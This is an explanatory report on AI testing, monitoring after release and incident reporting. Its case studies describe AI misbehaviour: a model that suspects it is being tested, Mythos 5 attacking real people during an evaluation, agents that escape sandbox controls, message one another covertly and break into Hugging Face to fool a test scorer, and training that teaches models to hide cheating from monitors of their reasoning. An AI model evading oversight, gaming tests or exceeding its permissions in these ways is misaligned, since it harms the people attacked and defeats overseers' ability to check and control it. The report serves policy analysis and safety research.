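If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the average would have been only about 61%. Errors therefore clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a test would reveal the occasional failures, but a tester finds the consistent ones only by happening to ask one of the questions the model always gets wrong.

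These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models had got wrong. People make mistakes on them too, with individual raters solving 91% of the original questions in the final set. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for some dangers than others. The results also show that a small difference on one try can become much larger when every answer has to be right, and this applies to safety tests too. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Some of that gap came from refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, the opposite of OpenAI's choice, because a model has no good reason to refuse a task such as counting mugs.

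Attackers can also try more than once. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model that reads it. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted these attacks at a rate of 99.79% per query. The security firm Gray Swan used a different collection of attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap between their results comes from repetition, but the 8.5% figure is probably more useful to a company facing persistent attackers.

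### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In a test AISI ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of how it tends to behave. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Across its pre-release tests, AISI has been tracking the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

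A model might wonder whether it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for a link between this suspicion and the model's choices in its own audit. An automated judge scored each transcript after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. The judge connected a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the test results are distorted but can't correct for it.

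Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar problem when it tested Astra. Astra's output identified the situation as a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo had only three days for testing and considered the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

A developer can partly check for the effect by excluding runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the original traffic. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. The check would miss cases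 where a model recognised the test but its written reasoning didn't show it.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, a failed test supports a fairly firm conclusion about it, much firmer than a passed test would. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

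### What testing has improved

Testing can reduce risk without proving that a model is safe. Comparisons between models remain useful despite many of the problems above, because both models take the same flawed test. In simulated office work, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data in 18.8% of runs, and Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke such outcomes, so neither rate should be expected in a real office, but the improvement is large enough to be worthwhile.

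Tests also find flaws in time to fix them. OpenAI's automated attackers discovered new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its safety rules) that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections before launch. Four private firms then looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms could see which layer of safeguards had blocked them, an advantage ordinary users don't have.

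The best evidence from outside the companies that repeated testing strengthens safeguards comes from AISI. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in late 2025. From one generation of models to the next, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours. The technology news site DIGIT puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

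That makes it plausible that testing contributed, though the developers were also investing heavily in safeguards for their own reasons, and no comparison separates the two effects. AISI's testers still got past the safeguards, and the several hours of expert work this took would deter a casual user but not a determined group. Once someone has succeeded, others may be able to copy the method in minutes until the developer notices and blocks it.

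SecureBio's tests of Astra support the same conclusion. With safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepted slightly fewer harmless requests, 95% compared with 99%. Astra still answered about one in six of the dangerous requests, although some of those answers may have been of little use. Safeguards against misuse have therefore improved, but AISI's evidence from December 2026 suggests that models have become harder to monitor for their own misbehaviour over the same period.

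### Two models with dangerous hacking skills

The strongest argument for testing is that results have changed how companies release models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and they used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The restriction gave defenders about two months before Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

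OpenAI faced a similar choice in the summer. OpenAI announced before the launch of Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level, and later confirmed the rating. It released the model to the public anyway, but limited what most people could do with it. Advanced cybersecurity work went first to a group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and then to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card describes these other safeguards:

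- training to refuse harmful requests, with a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers risky;
- automated classifiers that read conversations, and in some cases the model's internal activity, and block dangerous answers;
- a separate monitor that looks for the model exceeding its instructions and can pause many of the conversations it covers;
- reviews, restrictions and bans for suspicious accounts.

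Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and paused projects that did not yet comply.

In OpenAI's own tests, these measures limited Astra to completing 2.4% of requests for code showing that a software flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% for users with Daybreak Blue access. Both companies thus kept the most dangerous abilities for people they had vetted. But a stranger had to get access to Mythos Preview before trying to jailbreak it, whereas anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Astra. The advantage of OpenAI's approach was that the public got the rest of Astra's abilities immediately. By June, Anthropic had moved to much the same approach.

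Later evidence supports OpenAI's rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute had hardened without planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each compromised the network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The tests had no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests therefore measured the models' capabilities, and a member of the public should be able to do much less with the released version. Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

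### What a result triggers

A test result has consequences only if a company, a law or a contract specifies them. Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's Critical rating meant it needed safeguards even for internal use. California's SB 53 gives such commitments some legal force. Writing down a threshold in advance also makes it harder for executives to explain away a bad score just before a launch.

The developer still makes most of the important decisions. OpenAI chose the harms, tasks and thresholds, interpreted the mixed evidence on hacking, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Several of its choices for Astra were cautious. A more reckless company could choose differently and still publish a complete set of test results. Its regulator might object, but only after someone had looked closely enough to notice the difference.

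The monitorability of Astra's reasoning fell, but this bad result had no fixed consequence. OpenAI relied instead on the model's improved alignment. The evidence for that improvement came largely from tests of behaviour, which are the tests most undermined when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card did not state the limit.

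## Monitoring after release: what developers can see

Once a model is released, people use it in ways that no tester tried. How much of this use a developer can see depends mainly on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted model, and every answer, passes through computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls. The developer can check this traffic, block some of it and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do almost none of this.

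### From a logged conversation to a banned account

Monitoring a hosted model starts with logs. The developer records customers' prompts, the model's answers, and account details such as payment method and IP address. If the model works as an agent, the log can also include the commands it ran and the web pages it opened.

No company could employ enough people to read all this, so automated classifiers screen it first. A classifier estimates how likely a conversation is to involve, say, malware or a biological weapon. If the estimate is high enough, the system can block the answer at once or send the account to a human reviewer. Reviewers look at the account's history, search for other accounts that seem to belong to the same people, and decide whether to warn, restrict or ban them. Engineers can then fix the weakness the case revealed, for example by training the classifier on a trick it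 missed, and if the model is hosted, the fix reaches every customer at once.

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to find. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model each day and 10,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are seriously harmful. A classifier that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce 9,500 correct flags and about a million false ones. Checking every flag would take about 5,000 reviewers, each handling 200 a day, and more than 99% of the flags they checked would be false.

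A developer can pass the flagged conversations to a second, more careful classifier. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and discarded 99% of the false ones, about 19,000 would remain, nearly half of them correct, and a team of fewer than 100 people could review them. Together, the classifiers would still miss about 1,000 harmful conversations a day. These figures are invented, and the second step works this well only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both mistake chemistry homework for weapons research, for example, those false alarms will get through.

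Some misuse doesn't look harmful in any single conversation. Anyone might ask a model to polish an article, and the request contains nothing for a classifier to flag. An investigator may notice only later that the same account has been polishing articles by seven different journalists.

### What the laws require and leave open

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU AI Act focuses relatively little on people who misuse AI agents, while the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against misuse. Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk must keep monitoring them after release. Methods listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, watching social media and code-sharing sites, logging use in ways that protect privacy, and tracking breaches of the usage rules. A developer that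 builds its own products on its model must monitor those products too.

Under the Code, a developer must also repeat the full risk assessment if the circumstances that justified accepting a risk no longer hold. If the risk has become unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting the model's use or withdrawing it from the market. But the developer judges whether a risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, and the Code does not specify how much traffic developers must check, how long they must keep logs, or what share of misuse they must catch. Developers of models below the systemic-risk tier have no equivalent duty.

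California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must report those incidents to the state. The statute doesn't require the company to log conversations, run classifiers or look for misuse in general. A developer that never looked for fraud or propaganda could comply, since both normally fall far short of the statute's definition of a catastrophe.

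Privacy and confidentiality are good reasons not to make developers record everything. People tell these models about their illnesses, their divorces and their employers' secrets, and a large store of such conversations is a target for thieves. EU data-protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent that sorts someone's email also reads messages from people who never agreed to that. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that move personal data between the private and professional parts of someone's life.

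A developer can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by having software scan every conversation and showing human reviewers only the flagged ones. It can also remove names before analysing how customers use the model. Data without names is adequate for counting types of misuse but less useful for an investigation, which depends on working out who is behind an account.

Some business customers arrange for the developer not to keep their data. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't review the request later. If it learned in October that an account belonged to a criminal group, it couldn't look up what the group had done in June. It would also struggle to notice a harmful project that someone had split into many innocent-looking requests. Developers can reduce these risks by offering such terms only to customers they have vetted, but neither the Code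 nor SB 53 requires this.

### Two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes in detail what monitoring can catch. The company had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one apparently Iranian.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a fake research organisation in Latin America. They hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees wrote much of the centre's published material without AI. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

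According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they described posing as a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from Poland.

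The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have read.

A classifier looking for propaganda might have found the forged documents. The operators' reports to their superiors revealed much more, including work they had done without AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". The operators took credit in the reports for some events they hadn't caused, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with outside evidence.

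OpenAI exposed the Iranian campaign only after it had been publishing for 15 months, with articles under the seven false names appearing from July 2025 until October 2026. Banning the accounts did not remove articles that were already online, so any effect OpenAI had on those came from publishing its findings. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles, has since removed the false authors' pages, but posts by another of the invented journalists were still up on the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, when NPR reported the story.

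Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what share of such campaigns it catches. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had announced a ban on a different cluster of Russian accounts, which promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Regular discoveries could mean that OpenAI finds most campaigns, or that campaigns are so common that it finds some every month even if it misses most.

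### What a ban achieves

OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the operators reached them using VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Someone who can do that can probably also open a new account after a ban.

The effect of repeated bans depends on how quickly each side works. If a developer takes m days to find an operator and the operator takes d days to set up again, the operator is active for this share of the time:

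m / (m + d)

If the developer takes 90 days to find the operator and the operator takes three days to return, the operator is active 97% of the time. Cutting detection time to a week would reduce this to 70%. If detection still took 90 days but new accounts were harder to get, so that returning took 30 days, it would be 75%. A ban after a slow investigation therefore achieves little unless the operator also finds it hard to return. When another company's model would serve equally well, the operator may be active again in less than a day.

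Some operators return after a developer acts against them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts for videos, apparently for use with other models. In its work on scams, OpenAI found that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid being recognised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. When they do, each developer sees only part of the operation, and a ban removes only one of its tools.

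The ban's effect depends on what the operators used ChatGPT for. The Russian operators could still write reports to their superiors themselves, but more slowly. Linvill thinks the Iranians gained more from AI, because a few years ago an operation like theirs would have had much more trouble writing articles that legitimate outlets would publish. Losing ChatGPT should therefore hinder them more, at least until they find a replacement.

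Companies can make bans more effective by telling one another what they find. OpenAI and Meta have each shared information that contributed to further investigations and enforcement. A developer that watches an account for another month before banning it may discover the rest of the network, but it also lets the misuse continue.

### Open weights and resold access

Much misuse leaves the developer with no account to ban. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, describes this problem in attacks carried out largely by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers combine software written for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".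 An API lets other software send requests to a hosted model.

Resellers limit what a developer can see about who is using its model. A reseller obtains access to a hosted model and sells it to people who can't or don't want to open their own accounts. The developer still receives every request, so its classifiers can still block dangerous answers. But it sees the reseller's account instead of an attacker's, and one account may mix the traffic of hundreds of people. If the developer bans that account, the reseller can move its customers to another.

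With an open-weight model, the developer doesn't receive the requests. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer has the same monitoring duty as any other, but fewer of the Code's methods work.

| Method | Hosted model | Open-weight model that others run |
|---|---|---|
| Logging use | Works, within privacy limits | Not available |
| Tracking breaches of the rules on use | Works through accounts | Only if someone else reports them |
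| Feedback and rewards for reporting flaws | Works | Works |
| Watching social media and code-sharing sites | Works | Works |
| Correcting a flaw | Reaches every customer | Misses copies already downloaded |

Many customers use open-weight models through a hosting firm, which can monitor that use. But the firm may not look for misuse, and attackers who own suitable computers can run the models themselves.

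The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are noisy, so targets can easily detect them, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. A well-run organisation can therefore notice an attack that the model's developer could not have seen. Such defences help less against misuse that doesn't touch a defended network, such as planning a crime or running a romance scam.

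Open-weight models also have many legitimate users. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on 20 November that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use "is hard to track". They attribute the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

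The chairs, both Republicans, see this mainly as a threat from China and compare it with American networks' earlier dependence on Huawei equipment. For monitoring, where a model runs matters more than its nationality. An American developer would be just as unable to see how other companies used its open-weight model on their own systems. A company that runs a model itself can keep its own logs, and it has the advantage of keeping its customers' data from the developer. All three companies could brief the committees on how they used the models. A deployer can do some of the monitoring that the developer can't, if it has the staff and a reason to do it.

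The chairs also found that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The developer of a hosted model may still discover such a flaw through monitoring. If the model is open-weight, discovery depends on many separate users, each of whom may see one odd result and ignore it.

This limits how long monitoring can protect the public from any particular capability. Suppose a hosted model is the first that can carry out a certain kind of attack, and an open-weight model can do the same eight months later. Monitoring the hosted model could make the attack harder for those eight months, which would give defenders time to repair their systems. After that, attackers can use the open-weight model, which nobody monitors.

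### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers also monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. A coding agent may delete files without permission, or edit a failing test so that it passes. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a second model can check the text and flag problems, sometimes before the first model acts. The reasoning also helps developers tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, which can be difficult from the actions alone.

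Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the text reflects what the model is doing. A model learns to write reasoning that leads to good results in training, and that reasoning need not be honest. If readable text doesn't improve those results, the reasoning may become compressed or hard to read. A more capable model may also solve a problem without writing down much of its reasoning.

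Training can make this worse if it penalizes a model for what its reasoning reveals. Suppose a model earns points for passing a test but loses some whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. It can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training may reinforce the latter if cheating still earns points for passing.

A developer that read only the reasoning would then see fewer mentions of cheating and might conclude that the penalty was working. It would have to compare the reasoning with what the model did to find out whether the model was cheating less often.

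A rule on monitoring could easily encourage the same mistake. If a regulator judged developers by how often their models' reasoning contained suspicious passages, the easiest way to score better would be to train the models not to produce them. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets such a target, and here the lack of a numerical standard may help.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though this safeguard had weakened. According to Martino Lena, the company relied mainly on the model's alignment instead. Its argument, then, was that a model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring.

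Better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, but only if misbehaviour falls enough to offset the extra misses. If a monitor goes from missing one bad act in ten to missing nine in ten, the model has to misbehave one-ninth as often for the same number to get through. In OpenAI's own tests, the monitor caught far fewer of Astra's deliberate mistakes than of its predecessor's, while serious flags on employees' replayed tasks fell only by about half. The two changes can't simply be multiplied, because the tests measured different things and OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection in the first. But the results don't establish that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring.

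Alignment and monitoring are also supposed to compensate for each other's failures. But monitoring is most valuable when the developer is wrong about the model's alignment, and in that case alignment can't compensate for poor monitoring. OpenAI has other protections, including the separate monitor that can pause Astra's conversations. Monitors that check actions still work when the model's reasoning is uninformative, though they may detect a problem only after the model has begun to act.

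### Uses nobody predicted

Despite these gaps, monitoring can reveal uses that nobody thought to test for before release. A tester might check whether a model will write propaganda, but would have little reason to check whether it will edit a status report, since a model that refused would be useless in an office. Yet developers have more than once uncovered covert operations through status reports that users asked a model to edit.

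In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From those reports, OpenAI inferred a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

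Monitoring has also helped developers connect activities that looked separate from outside. In a Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2025, the operators posted short comments on X and placed long articles critical of the United States in Latin American news outlets. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said that OpenAI could not have connected the two without seeing how the operators used AI. In other cases, monitoring has uncovered familiar crimes carried out with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators used ChatGPT themselves alongside an automated chatbot.

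These successes matter especially for general-purpose models, because a developer can't list all of a model's uses in advance. But they all came from hosted models, and from a company that employs investigators to follow up odd patterns. The investigators had searchable records and enough information to link accounts. A developer that deletes its logs quickly, or relies entirely on classifiers trained on known kinds of misuse, would probably have missed the status reports.

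Someone must also be able to act on the discovery in time. A developer can take a few days to ban whoever is running a slow propaganda campaign, but an agent breaking into a network may finish within hours. Only the developer's automatic controls or the target's own defences are likely to stop an attack that fast. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check only periodically are poorly equipped to oversee agents or intervene in what they do.

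Finally, developers can detect misuse only if the people responsible reveal it. The Russian operators did so by using OpenAI's service to write candid reports to their superiors, which OpenAI could read. OpenAI has now published this, and a more careful group could write its next report with an open-weight model or without AI.

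## Incident reporting and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Developers can keep problems they find through monitoring to themselves unless the law requires disclosure. Incident reporting duties are meant to get this information to a public authority, and most of them are very new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California's took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The intrusion made it much clearer what the EU and Californian rules do and don't cover.

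### What triggers a report

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible measures to correct them. National authorities receive the report too where appropriate. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

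- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn wide criticism from industry.

SB 53 uses a different term, critical safety incident, and O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) lists the four types:

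- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the files that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a model deceives its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer uses.

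The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it, and it applies only if there are signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
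| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services (for 15-day reports) |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor, from January 2027 |

The Code of Practice sets more precise EU deadlines, giving signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten or fifteen for most other harms. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that both states use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident. Companies there will have to report faster than in California, but the law will cover almost no additional incidents.

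The EU and California mainly require developers to report harm that has already happened. If a model escaped its developer's control and an engineer stopped it before it did any damage, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

### From the first warning to the published reports

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. In July 2026, the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

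| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages through an improvised channel, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of a shared internal system, and take it offline |
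| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own models. It tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
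| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the intrusion. The people who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not realise that agents had been sending one another messages or why that mattered, although another team had seen them do so in May. The company had the information it needed, but not in one place. It fixed the flaws it had found, and on 6 July it told the outside vendor whose software the agents had exploited. It restarted the tests the next day, and the agents found another way out.

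Hugging Face detected the intruder and began containing it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts OpenAI's delay at about a week. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that they could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

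OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. It also notified the AI Office. But OpenAI's (2026) first public account, posted on 21 July, did not mention the warnings in May and June, which came out over the following weeks. In the technical report, the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post on the same day, it went further and said that they "should have".

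### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI's own report did not give this number, but the company confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

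METR also gave a different account of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them and are trying to cover up how they got them.

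The tests had contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training its models to say when a task is broken, or to stop. It might not have prioritised this training if it had investigated only how the agents got out.

METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and invited the team back twice when it said that it needed more data. The investigation still had serious limits:

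- OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the warnings in May, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself.
- They agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked.
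- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says that it removed nothing important without the report saying so.
- There was so much material that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and METR describes these as often unreliable.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

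There is good independent evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why OpenAI's staff let the tests go on. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question. For a regulator, the staff's reasons may matter more than the agents' actions, because managers' decisions are what a reporting law can most easily influence.

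### Where OpenAI was not looking

OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an automated reviewer used in the company's products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It also estimates that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Neither was running on these tests. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

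OpenAI had a reason to turn off refusals and filters, because they can hide what a model is able to do. It could still have kept a monitor running that only reads what the model is doing and alerts a person if something looks wrong, since this would not hide the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires such a monitor for all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

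Before July, OpenAI monitored its products, most of its own staff's use of coding agents and many of its large training runs, but left a gap in the tests where its models were most capable and least restrained. The Code's requirements for monitoring how people use a model wouldn't have closed that gap, because they apply only from release.

OpenAI's estimate probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness, because the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident and then checked whether the improved version would have caught the same behaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, one reached the on-call staff, who linked it to the right test but let the test continue.

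### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

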